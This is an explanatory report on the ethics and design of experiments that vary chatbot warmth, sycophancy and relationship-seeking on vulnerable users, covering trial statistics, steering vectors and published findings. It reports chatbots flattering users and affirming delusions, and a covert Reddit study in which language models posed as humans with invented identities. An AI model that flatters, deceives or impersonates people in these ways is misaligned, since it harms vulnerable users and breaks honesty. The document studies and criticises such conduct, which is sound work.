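# The ethics of experiments that vary AI behaviour on potentially vulnerable users

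## What are these experiments, and who might be harmed by them?

In an experiment that varies AI behaviour, researchers or companies give people versions of the same chatbot that behave differently, then compare how those people fare. Suppose two lonely people agree to use a chatbot every day. The researchers randomly assign one of them a warm version, which uses her name, asks about her day and tells her that it missed her. The other gets a formal version that only answers his questions. After a month, the researchers ask both how lonely they feel, how often they see friends, and how hard they would find it to give the chatbot up. Comparing only two people can't show whether the tone made a difference, because one of them might have lost a job or fallen in love that month. With several hundred people on each version, the effects of such events roughly even out, and any remaining difference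 between the groups probably comes from the tone.

Suppose the warm group ends the month lonelier than the formal group. That would be worth knowing, because companies offer warm chatbots to enormous numbers of people. It would also mean that the researchers left some participants lonelier by giving them the warm version instead of the formal one.

### What differs between versions

Besides tone, researchers can vary how readily a chatbot praises users, whether it remembers earlier conversations, and whether it pushes back or plays along when a user writes something false or alarming. Two important behaviours are sycophancy and relationship-seeking. A sycophantic chatbot tends to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. A relationship-seeking chatbot acts as a friend, for instance by claiming feelings or showing personal interest.

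The easiest way to produce a version of a chatbot is to write a system prompt, a set of hidden instructions that tell it how to behave before the user writes anything. Developers can also train the model to behave a certain way by rewarding the replies they want. Researchers can also adjust the model while it runs by adding a steering vector to its internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. This strengthens or weakens a trait by a chosen amount, so they can create five grades of warmth rather than just the "warm" and "formal" versions a prompt might produce.

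No version of a chatbot is neutral, including the one already on sale. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, cite research in which popular models validated users 50% more than humans did, even in potentially harmful scenarios. To test a version's effect, an experiment has to assign users to it at random, because users who choose their own version may already differ. For example, OpenAI lets ChatGPT's customers pick a personality such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. People who pick the friendly one may well have been lonelier to begin with.

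### Three settings

People in these experiments vary greatly in how much they know about them. In a randomised trial with consenting participants, researchers recruit people and randomly assign them to groups, called arms, that use different versions of the AI. Participants may not know which arm they are in, but they know that they are in a study and can leave it. In autumn 2024, after OpenAI had given ChatGPT a more humanlike voice, the company and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied how the chatbot affected people's emotional well-being by recruiting 981 participants to use it daily for a month.

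In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns its users to different versions of a product and compares the results, usually without telling the users. OpenAI ran one before its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the winning version was the one whose replies users preferred and which brought them back daily. A company cannot tell from those measures whether a user returns because the chatbot is useful or because they have stopped talking to anybody else.

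In a covert field experiment, researchers study people in a place where they already talk to each other, without telling them that a study exists or that a machine is writing to them. People in an A/B test at least know that they are using a chatbot. Trott's *Informed consent is central to research ethics* describes a covert experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change their minds. Researchers apparently based at the University of Zurich had language models pose as ordinary members. They used prompts to vary the models' behaviour, and in at least one condition the model tailored its argument to the likely identity or background of the person it was answering. The prompts allowed invented life stories, and the models posed as a Black man in some comments and as a domestic violence shelter worker in others. The forum has about 3.8 million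 members, none of whom had agreed to take part. Its moderators learned of the study after it ended and wrote that they would have refused permission.

The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that the subject was very important to society, and that the comments did little harm. Trott finds the last two claims hard to reconcile. Anyone who thinks machine persuasion is dangerous enough to justify breaking a forum's rules has little reason to assume that their own use of it was harmless. The same objection applies to an experimenter who gives people a flattering chatbot because she is worried about the effects of flattery.

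### Why vulnerability matters

A vulnerable user is someone whom a given chatbot behaviour would harm more easily than most people, or who is less able to protect their own interests. Vulnerability depends as much on the behaviour as on the person. A chatbot that calls a shopkeeper's mediocre plan brilliant may cost him some money. The same flattery may turn another man's new suspicion that strangers are following him into a delusion, a fixed belief that persists despite contrary evidence.

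Olisaeloka and colleagues propose a loop in which a user confides an odd belief, the chatbot affirms it, sometimes with invented facts, and the user comes back more convinced. They suggest that lost sleep strengthens the loop, as does isolation, because nobody else is around to object. They cite a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis (a loss of contact with reality that involves delusions or hallucinations) who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and assured her that she was not crazy. She had also been sleeping badly and taking a prescribed stimulant, so the chatbot was at most one cause among several. Olisaeloka and colleagues add that an existing illness may instead drive people into long sessions, which then make it worse. Case reports cannot settle which came first. The main scientific argument for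 a randomised trial is that it can at least show whether the chatbot's behaviour makes a difference, because random assignment spreads ill and healthy people across all its arms.

### How many people are at risk

The best-known figures come from OpenAI, the company with the most users. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.15% have conversations that include explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. By December 2026 OpenAI's count had reached 1.2 billion, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*. OpenAI appears not to have published newer percentages, so the last column of the table assumes that the October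 2025 ones still hold.

| Sign in a given week | Share of users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Heightened attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

These numbers are rough. The rows can't be added up, because one person can show several signs. The user count is also uncertain, since a person with two accounts or devices may be counted twice. Detection errors are a bigger problem. If a detector wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, those errors alone would account for five of the seven users flagged in every 10,000. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough of the real cases. There must also be people in serious trouble who never mention it in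 their chats.

Above all, the percentages count distress among ChatGPT's users, whatever brought it on. Many of these people would have been ill without a chatbot.

Hospital records come closer to measuring harm. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words related to AI, kept the patients with a psychosis diagnosis and read their notes by hand. They judged that chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 of 215,712 mental health patients, or 0.013%, according to Lee (2026) in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean account of the study. In 18 of the 28, the chatbot had amplified existing distorted ideas, and in three it had set off symptoms in someone who had none. A similar search in Denmark found 38 patients with documented harm from chatbots, most often delusions, suicidality and self-harm, as Olisaeloka and colleagues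 report. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* puts the number of patients in that search at nearly 54,000. That makes the Danish rate about 0.07%, five times Vanderbilt's, though for a wider range of harms.

Both searches probably undercount, since a chatbot appears in the notes only if a patient mentions it or a clinician asks. This helps explain the gap between OpenAI's hundreds of thousands and Vanderbilt's 28. OpenAI's figure also covers signs of illness from any cause in a worldwide population, while Vanderbilt's covers only patients at a single medical centre whose notes implicated a chatbot.

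The Vanderbilt records also give some indication of who is most at risk. Of the 28 patients, 17 (61%) were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 18% of a group of patients who used chatbots in everyday ways. That group had only 17 people, so the difference is suggestive at best. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, says the study suggests that first-episode patients may be especially vulnerable to chatbots that validate distorted beliefs. If so, age matters too. Psychosis most often begins between 18 and 21, and 22% of Americans that age use generative AI for mental health advice, according to RAND data cited in Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*. People close to a first episode usually have no diagnosis yet, so a trial that excluded everyone with a diagnosed psychotic illness would still admit them.

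Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a much larger number. They write that people prone to delusional thinking, whom clinicians consider among the most vulnerable to constant validation, could make up 5% to 15% of the population. They attribute the range to "studies" without naming any, so readers can't check how proneness was defined or measured. Applied to 1.2 billion users, the range would mean 60 to 180 million people. Proneness is not illness, and if most of those people were falling ill in a way that showed in their conversations, OpenAI's weekly figure would be far above 0.07%. The range is better read as a rough guess at how many people might be more affected by flattery than average.

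### The principles of research ethics

Doctors and psychologists had to decide which experiments on people were acceptable long before chatbots existed. In the United States, the usual starting point is *The Belmont Report*, which a national commission wrote and the federal health department (HHS) published in 1979. Its background was Nazi doctors' experiments on concentration camp prisoners and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left rural Black men with syphilis untreated long after an effective treatment became available. The commission settled on three principles.

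Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and protecting those whose ability to decide is reduced. In practice it calls for informed consent, which means that someone able to decide freely agrees to take part after being told what matters to the decision. Researchers should therefore tell the two lonely people described at the start, in words they can follow, that the study could leave them feeling worse and that they may quit. Someone in a manic episode might hear all of this and still be unable to weigh it when deciding whether to take part.

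Beneficence requires researchers to avoid harm, and to maximise the possible benefits and minimise the possible harms of their work. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from the results. A company would violate justice if it tested risky versions of its AI on users of its free service and kept the safest one for paying subscribers.

The commission admitted that principles this general do not decide particular cases. An ethics review board, called an institutional review board (IRB) in the United States, does that, and it must approve research on people before the research starts. Its members ask whether the study needs human participants, whether the researchers have reduced the risks to those the research question requires, whether the likely knowledge justifies the remaining risks, and how participants will learn of the study and agree to it. Researchers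 who want to involve vulnerable people have to show why that is appropriate. Approval does not guarantee good conduct, since a board at the University of Zurich had apparently approved the Reddit experiment.

Some chatbot experiments don't fit well into the commission's distinction between research and practice. The commission defined research as testing a hypothesis to add to general knowledge, and practice as aiming only at the good of a particular patient or client. An A/B test has a hypothesis, but its purpose is to improve a product, and it is not care for a particular person. The commission declined to make any policy on social experimentation and, in a footnote, left the matter to a successor body.

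The commission did recognise that "even avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful", and that the learning may itself put people at risk. This is a problem for chatbot experiments because the people whose reactions researchers most need to understand are also those the experiments could hurt most. If participants resemble ChatGPT's users, OpenAI's percentages imply that a trial of 981 people will contain, on average, fewer than one who shows signs of psychosis or mania in any given week. The trial's average result could be reassuring and reveal nothing about such people. An A/B test on a million users would reach about 700 of them, but without asking for their consent. To learn how they react with their consent, researchers would have to seek out people who are lonely, depressed or close to delusion, and give some of them the version they suspect of making such people worse.

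## How does varying a chatbot's behaviour show who is sensitive to it?

To find out whom a friendly chatbot harms, researchers must first define "friendly". Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, broke relationship-seeking into behaviours that a reader can spot in a transcript. Some make the chatbot seem human, such as joking, displaying emotion or claiming personal experiences. Others build a bond, such as confiding more over the weeks or taking an interest in the user's life. This list allowed the team to check that its versions of the chatbot differed, and it allows others to repeat the trial with a different model.

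### The steps of a trial

Researchers build versions of a chatbot that behave differently and compare how they affect users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial that the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI ran with 981 people. The team wrote system prompts that made one voice version of ChatGPT professional and another emotionally engaging, and compared both with ordinary text chat. The prompts changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded, so the trial can't separate the effects of tone and words.

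A pilot can catch problems before hundreds of people encounter them. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied chatbots that tailor relationship advice to the person asking. When they read the conversations of 119 pilot participants, they noticed that the model sometimes heightened the emotion of an exchange. They rewrote the instructions for every version of the chatbot before the main trial of 992 participants.

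The researchers also have to check that the versions differ in the intended way. Kirk and colleagues asked 297 people to rate conversations on scales such as "cold" to "warm" and "tool" to "friend", and to rate their coherence separately. Perceived relationship-seeking rose steadily with the setting, while coherence barely changed. If coherence had collapsed, people in the warmest arm might have been reacting to that instead. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, checked transcripts. Their ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the user's initial leaning than if it opposed it. A prompt for more sycophancy widened the gap to 59 points. Without a check like this, researchers who find no difference in outcomes can't tell whether the behaviour is harmless or the versions were much the same.

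Before participants use the chatbot, they answer questions about their loneliness, mood and social life. These answers make small effects easier to detect. In Fang and colleagues' trial, each extra point of loneliness at the start went with 0.88 points at the end, so most of the spread in final scores came from differences that existed before the trial, and the analysis could adjust for them. The answers also define the groups that researchers will compare. If researchers don't ask about unusual beliefs at the start, they can't find out later whether people who held them reacted differently, because the chatbot may have changed the answers by then. Some traits can't be measured before the chatbot has had a chance to affect them. Fang and colleagues first measured emotional dependence on the chatbot after a week of use, when some of the effect may already have happened.

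Researchers next assign participants to versions of the chatbot at random. Kirk and colleagues assigned each participant one of five intensities of relationship-seeking, one of two kinds of topic (emotional or political), and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier chats. Every participant counted towards all three comparisons, so a trial of about 2,000 people had roughly 400 at each intensity. Participants should not know which version they have, as in the trials behind *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026). They can see that their chatbot is friendly, but not that the researchers are varying friendliness.

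Participants then use the chatbot, for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks in Kirk and colleagues' trial. Researchers can assign the version, but participants largely decide how long they talk. In Fang and colleagues' trial, average use ranged from one minute a day to almost 28, and heavier users were lonelier at the end. The chatbot may have made them lonelier, or they may have talked longer because they were lonely. Adjusting for time doesn't solve this problem, because the version also affects how long people talk. Participants used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4, so holding time constant removes the part of the voice's effect that came from longer use.

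At the end, the participants answer the same questions again, and the researchers compare the arms. Kirk and colleagues also tested behaviour by letting participants choose between finishing at once and staying, for no extra pay, to say goodbye to the chatbot. They also checked who had left early, because if the unhappiest users of the warm version had quit, the results from those who remained would have made it look safe. Of the people who started using the chatbot, 91% reached the final session, and no arm lost noticeably more than the others.

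### Prompts and steering vectors

It is hard to set a precise dose with prompts, because nobody knows whether "very warm" is twice as warm as "fairly warm". Kirk and colleagues instead used a steering vector, which they trained on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one in each pair relationship-seeking and the other relationship-avoiding. They added the vector to the activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model. A multiplier, λ, sets the dose. At +1 the model gets the full push towards friendliness, at −1 an equal push away from it, and at 0 no push. Participants got −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. Attachment peaked at 0.5, so a trial of only the two extremes would have missed the peak.

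To compare the two methods, the team wrote prompts asking GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for matching levels of relationship-seeking, and had a language model score the replies from 1 to 10. Increasing λ by one unit raised the score by 2.39 points, while the equivalent step in a prompt raised it by 1.83 points in Claude and 0.78 in GPT-4o. Larger steps make the chatbot's behaviour differ more between experimental groups, so a real effect is easier to detect. But the prompts ran on different models from the vector, so differences between the models may explain some of the gap, and a better-written prompt might have narrowed it.

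The second test measured whether users could undo the treatment. Midway through a conversation, simulated users asked the chatbot to talk like a close friend or to act more like a tool. The steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points, while the prompted versions' scores dropped by 3.9 to 4.5. Llama's score also shifted without the vector, so the stability came from the steering. But Kirk and colleagues ran this test at λ = ±1.5, and no trial participant got more than ±1, so the versions participants used may have been easier to change.

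Steering keeps a chatbot warm even when a user asks it to change, which helps the experimenter. If half the people in the warm arm could make their chatbot formal, the arms would become more alike and the trial would understate the effect of warmth. But this stability also removes a protection for participants. Someone who feels herself getting too attached, and asks the chatbot to stop acting like a friend, can't change its behaviour without leaving the trial. Steering and prompting also answer slightly different questions. Steering shows how warmth affects people who keep getting it, while prompting shows what happens to people who start with a warm chatbot and can ask it to change, which is closer to how people use commercial products. The difference could be large for vulnerable users if they are less likely than others to ask.

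Steering can also change more than the intended trait. When Kirk and colleagues raised the steering strength λ from −1.5 to 1.5, their model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% to 88.6%. If people given the warmer model fare worse, the cause may be its sycophancy rather than its friendliness.

A multiplier also has no natural unit. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that stronger steering first increased a trait and then reduced it, while the replies became steadily less coherent. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how strongly a model expressed a trait at each setting and used the resulting curve to choose settings for new questions. In one model, requests for sycophancy of 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a 100-point scale produced scores of 12.9, 37.1, 56.3 and 80.5. Across seven traits and three models, the average miss was 4.7 to 6.2 points, counting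 only targets the models could reach. That is accurate enough to distinguish a dose of 40 from one of 60. However, a language model did the scoring, and Jin and colleagues used much smaller models than Kirk and colleagues did, so a trial would still need people to confirm that they notice the differences between doses.

### Average effects and subgroup effects

In the example of the warm and formal chatbots from the start of the report, let Y be a participant's loneliness after a month, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each participant has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is her score if she gets the warm version, and Y(0) is her score if she gets the formal one. The effect of warmth on her is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because she gets only one version.

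Researchers can estimate the average effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E is the average over everyone in the population, by subtracting the formal arm's mean score from the warm arm's. This works because assignment is random, so the formal arm's mean is roughly what the warm arm's would have been without the warmth.

To find out who is sensitive, let V = 1 for vulnerable people and V = 0 for everyone else. The average effect is τ₁ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | V = 1] on vulnerable people and τ₀ = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | V = 0] on the others, where the vertical bar means "among people with". The subgroup effect is τ₁ − τ₀. If vulnerable people make up a fraction p of the population, the average effect on everyone is pτ₁ + (1 − p)τ₀.

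This average can hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose that 5% of users are vulnerable, that warmth makes them 10 points lonelier, and that it makes everyone else half a point less lonely. The average effect is 0.05 × 10 − 0.95 × 0.5, or 0.025 points, which would look like no effect in any trial. The subgroup effect, which is the difference between the effects on the two groups, is 10.5 points. Statisticians call it a qualitative interaction when a treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, as *Multiple testing when many p-values are uniformly conservative* (2017) explains.

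A subgroup effect means that changing the chatbot's behaviour affects one group more than another. A difference in outcomes between the groups isn't enough to show this, because lonely people tend to end a trial lonely whichever version they get. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which researchers split the chatbot users into vulnerable and non-vulnerable groups, using five measures such as self-esteem and loneliness. The two groups reported similar social impacts from their daily chats, but this compares people within one arm. To test for a subgroup effect, the researchers would also need to subtract the gap between vulnerable and non-vulnerable people in the other arm.

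For outcomes that people either have or don't have, researchers often convert the average effect into a number needed to harm, which is 1 divided by the difference in risk between the arms. Kirk and colleagues put this number at 23 for a pattern in which people want the chatbot more while liking it less. The pattern was therefore about 4 percentage points more common with relationship-seeking versions than with relationship-avoiding ones. The trial can't show which participants would not have developed the pattern with a relationship-avoiding version, since some people who used those versions developed it too.

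### Compared with what?

Everything above depends on Y(0), which the researchers determine when they choose the comparison arm. In *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?*, Ben Tappin (2026) argues that a chatbot's effect depends on what people would have done otherwise, so it is not a fixed property of the chatbot. For example, the same chatbot can look harmful if people would otherwise have spent the evening with friends, but helpful if they would have spent it brooding.

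One of Tappin's examples is *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), in which people discussed their own conflicts with a chatbot. In the live trial, one system prompt told the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other told it to treat them as the opposite. Tappin points out that, without the trial, few people would have consulted an AI instructed to condemn them. They might have asked a husband or a friend, who may well have taken their side too. The trial measures the difference between approval and condemnation, and the researchers checked that their approving version endorsed users about as often as commercial chatbots do. But it can't show that people are worse off for having used a flattering chatbot.

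In Conlon and Schwardmann's trial, participants said which way they were leaning on a decision, then talked to an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or none, and then decided. How bad the more sycophantic chatbot looks depends on what it is compared with. It did less than the ordinary chatbot to bring people with opposite leanings closer together, but compared with no chatbot, it did not push them detectably further apart. The first comparison matters to a company choosing between two system prompts, and the second to a parent wondering whether a teenager should ask chatbots for advice.

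Fang and colleagues' four-week study had no group without a chatbot, and they acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the slight fall in loneliness. Researchers who add such a group must still decide what its members should do instead. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial of 296 first-year students at the University of British Columbia in which a supportive chatbot did no better than a one-sentence daily journal, while texting a random fellow student reduced loneliness. With only the journal for comparison, the researchers would have missed that texting another student worked better. Tappin notes that critics of a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, objected to its waiting-list comparison because knowing that help exists but isn't available yet may make people feel worse.

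The choice of comparison matters even more for subgroup effects, because vulnerable people often have different alternatives to the chatbot. Without it, a sociable student may ring her sister while an isolated one lies awake. A trial could then find that the chatbot helps the isolated student more, even though both react to it in the same way. Comparing two versions of the same chatbot that differ in warmth is a better way to find out who is sensitive to warmth itself, because people in both arms then spend their time similarly.

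### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a trial splits n participants equally between two arms, and scores within each arm have variance σ². Each arm's mean then has variance 2σ²/n, so the estimated average effect, which is the difference between the two means, has variance 4σ²/n.

The estimated effect on vulnerable people uses only pn participants, so its variance is 4σ²/(pn). For everyone else, the variance is 4σ²/((1 − p)n). The subgroup effect is the difference between these two estimates, so its variance is their sum, 4σ²/(np(1 − p)), which is 1/(p(1 − p)) times the variance of the average effect. An appendix to *Utilising high-dimensional data in randomised clinical trials* (2023) derives the same factor and shows that the required sample grows in proportion to it.

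Akbulut and colleagues calculated that they needed 380 people per arm to have at least a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 standard deviations. A two-arm trial would therefore need 760 people. The table shows what happens if the researchers instead look for a subgroup effect of the same size.

| What the trial looks for | Variance multiplier | Participants needed | Vulnerable participants among them |
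|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect | 1 | 760 | any number |
| Subgroup effect, 50% vulnerable | 4 | 3,040 | 1,520 |
| Subgroup effect, 20% vulnerable | 6.25 | 4,750 | 950 |
| Subgroup effect, 5% vulnerable | 21 | 16,000 | 800 |
| Subgroup effect, 0.07% vulnerable | 1,430 | 1.09 million | 760 |

The table overstates the required sample if vulnerable people react much more strongly than others, since the required sample falls with the square of the effect. A subgroup effect three times as large would need a ninth as many participants, or about 1,800 instead of 16,000 when 5% are vulnerable. Researchers can also gain precision by measuring loneliness on a scale instead of sorting people into "lonely" and "not lonely". *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021) points out that the usual way of doing this assumes a straight-line relationship, here between loneliness and the size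 of the effect. If only the loneliest people react, a straight line will wrongly attribute some of the effect to less lonely people.

The last row uses OpenAI's 0.07% estimate for possible psychosis or mania. Studying just 200 such people, 100 in each arm, would mean enrolling about 286,000 users. Those 200 people would be enough to reliably detect only effects of around 0.4 standard deviations or more. At the £12 an hour that Kirk and colleagues paid participants, four weeks of short weekday chats with 286,000 people would cost £6 million to £12 million, not counting time spent on questionnaires. OpenAI could run an A/B test on that many people, fewer than one in 3,000 of its weekly users, without paying them.

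Detection errors further increase the number of people a trial needs. If five of every seven flagged users were healthy, as in the earlier example, and reacted like everybody else, the measured subgroup effect would shrink to two-sevenths of its true size. The trial would then need about 12 times as many people, or 3.5 million.

Researchers can avoid most of this by recruiting vulnerable people on purpose. Under Akbulut and colleagues' assumptions, 760 vulnerable participants would be enough to measure the effect in this group, but about 380 of them would get the version suspected of being harmful.

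### Searching for sensitive groups

A team that finds no average effect may look for a subgroup that the chatbot did affect. With the usual threshold of p < 0.05, each test of a characteristic that makes no difference has a 5% chance of a false positive. For k independent tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 14% for three tests and 64% for twenty. *Cumulative subgroup analysis to reduce waste in clinical research for individualised medicine* reports simulated trials with one characteristic that mattered and three that didn't. With 400 patients per arm, the trials detected the real subgroup effect 10.1% of the time and found at least one false one 14.2% of the time. This is a realistic worry for chatbot trials, since Kirk and colleagues had about 400 people at each intensity.

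*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested whether six characteristics chosen in advance, including attachment anxiety and time since the breakup, changed how much a chatbot session eased people's distress. None made a statistically significant difference, and neither did people's initial distress. Unplanned analyses suggested that men benefited more than women (p = 0.003) and younger people more than older ones (p = 0.044). A strict correction for multiple testing multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, here nine, which raises the p-value to 0.027 for sex and 0.40 for age. The difference between men and women may therefore be real, but the age difference could easily be due to chance.

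Another common mistake is to conclude that lonely people are more sensitive because the effect is statistically significant among them but not among the rest. The two effects may be nearly the same size, with one just reaching significance and the other just missing it. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, recommends testing whether the effects differ from each other. It cites a survey of 50 trial reports, 35 of which included subgroup analyses, but only 42% of those 35 used such a test.

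Pre-registration is the main remedy for searching through many outcomes and subgroups until something looks significant. Before collecting data, researchers publish which outcomes and subgroups they will examine, the cutoff for counting a user as vulnerable, and which tests they will use. Readers can then tell which findings were predicted and which emerged only after the researchers looked at the data. Kirk and colleagues pre-registered their trials, listed their departures from the plan, and corrected for the number of tests with a method that limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones.

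A strict significance threshold is risky when testing for harm, because a missed effect leaves vulnerable people exposed to a dangerous chatbot, while a false alarm might lead a company to tone down a harmless one. *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* describes a trend towards accepting p < 0.10 in subgroup tests, partly because these tests have low power and can easily miss a real effect. For chatbot trials, a reasonable compromise is to name a few vulnerable groups in advance and test those at the looser threshold. Researchers can't pre-register a vulnerability that nobody has thought of, such as lost sleep before doctors began to suspect it. A team that finds one by chance needs a second trial to confirm it, and that trial would have to expose more of the people who appear to be at risk.

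## What have trials with consenting participants found?

Trials lasting up to four weeks have found that a chatbot's manner affects how attached people become to it and how they judge their own behaviour, but have detected almost no effect on average mental health. Nearly all the participants came from the general population, so the trials provide much less evidence about people who are already unwell.

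### Loneliness and time spent talking

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned each of their 981 participants to use ChatGPT through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice. They also randomly assigned each person one of three kinds of conversation: personal questions, such as what they were most grateful for; impersonal questions, such as how historical events shaped technology; or anything they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people. Everyone was supposed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days.

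In March 2025 the team reported that the voices seemed to benefit users. Compared with text users who spent the same time chatting, users of the engaging voice were 0.03 points less lonely (on a scale from 1 to 4) and 0.11 points less emotionally dependent on the chatbot (on a scale from 1 to 5). These advantages faded among people who talked for longer. Personal conversations left people 0.03 points lonelier than open-ended ones, but 0.06 points less dependent.

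The team reached a different conclusion in a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). According to the abstract, they detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. People who cite this trial as evidence that an engaging voice reduces loneliness are relying on the older analysis.

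The abstract gives no reason for the change, but the March analysis's adjustment for time could explain much of it. The adjustment hides any effect that came from longer use. It also undoes the balance that random assignment created between the arms, because it compares different kinds of people. Talking for six minutes a day is typical with the engaging voice, but someone who does so with text is unusually keen. If keen people tend to become more dependent anyway, text will look worse than voice at equal usage times even if neither has any effect.

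A rough calculation shows how much this matters. In the March analysis, heavier users were more dependent, by 0.10 points for each extra minute a day if the published coefficient is per minute. People with the engaging voice talked for 1.8 minutes longer than text users, which corresponds to 0.18 points. Subtracting their 0.11-point advantage leaves them about 0.07 points *more* dependent overall. The same calculation for loneliness gives a difference of 0.02 points. Differences this small fit better with the later conclusion.

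The versions of the chatbot behaved differently, but at about five minutes of use a day for a month, these differences had no detectable effect on how people fared. The team used a language model to classify the chatbot's messages. It flagged 14% of the engaging voice's messages for ignoring users' boundaries, compared with 3% of the text version's. It classified 47% of the text version's messages as empathetic, but only 29% of the neutral voice's.

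The link between heavy use and bad outcomes doesn't show that use caused the harm, because participants chose how long to talk. Adjusting for their loneliness at the start doesn't account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week, that might make someone both lonelier and keener to talk. To find out whether time itself does harm, researchers would have to assign how long participants talk, for example by asking half to talk for five minutes a day and the other half for thirty.

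The trial also had few participants who were already attached to chatbots. After the first week, the average dependence score was 1.45, close to the minimum of 1, and 71.5% of participants had never used a companion chatbot. In exploratory analyses, people who had used one before ended the month more dependent, and people who tended to avoid their own emotions ended it lonelier. These differences between groups don't show whether the trial's treatments affected some groups more than others.

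*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* included a group without a chatbot, unlike Fang and colleagues' trial. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano asked 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or the effects they reported on their relationships. But the trial was small and could easily have missed a moderate harm or benefit. An effect had to be about 0.45 standard deviations or larger for the trial to have at least an 80% chance of detecting it.

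Participants who saw Replika as more humanlike said it had helped their relationships more, yet they scored no better on a questionnaire about social health. They may have been mistaken about the benefit, or the questionnaire may not have measured the kind of help they got. Wanting someone to talk to predicted who would see Replika as humanlike, but loneliness did not. Researchers who look only for lonely people may therefore miss some of those most inclined to bond with a chatbot.

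Other comparisons have been more favourable to chatbots. In one experiment that Tappin describes, 15 minutes with a chatbot eased loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube did not help. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026), a review by a researcher who worked on that experiment, the relief recurred during a week of daily use but did not build up. De Freitas also cites a six-week trial in which students given a wellness chatbot reported better well-being than students without one.

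### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

Addiction researchers distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. Kirk and colleagues tested whether liking and wanting diverge when people use a relationship-seeking chatbot for a month. Of their 3,534 participants, 1,506 had only one session and answered questions again a month later.

In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a scale from 0 to 100. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people came to find the relationship-seeking versions less engaging and the relationship-avoiding ones more so. A company that tests a friendlier chatbot for a few days would therefore overestimate how much customers will enjoy it a month later.

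Attachment grew over the same month. Every Friday, participants rated how sad they were that the week's conversations were over. People with relationship-seeking versions were 6 points sadder on average. Sadness increased in every group, slightly faster with the warmer versions, even though participants felt less understood by the chatbot over time. Most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose the chatbot for good, so part of it may be a reaction to the end of the trial. People with the warmer versions also rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, an effect that did not appear after a single session.

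Engagement and the desire for future companionship, like attachment, peaked at a steering strength of 0.5 and fell at the warmest setting. The team also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and estimated that the median 2025 model was about as friendly as their own at a steering strength of 0.28. If commercial models affect people as the steered one did, a company that made its chatbot somewhat friendlier than the median 2025 model would increase users' attachment, but would lose some of that attachment if it made the chatbot much friendlier still.

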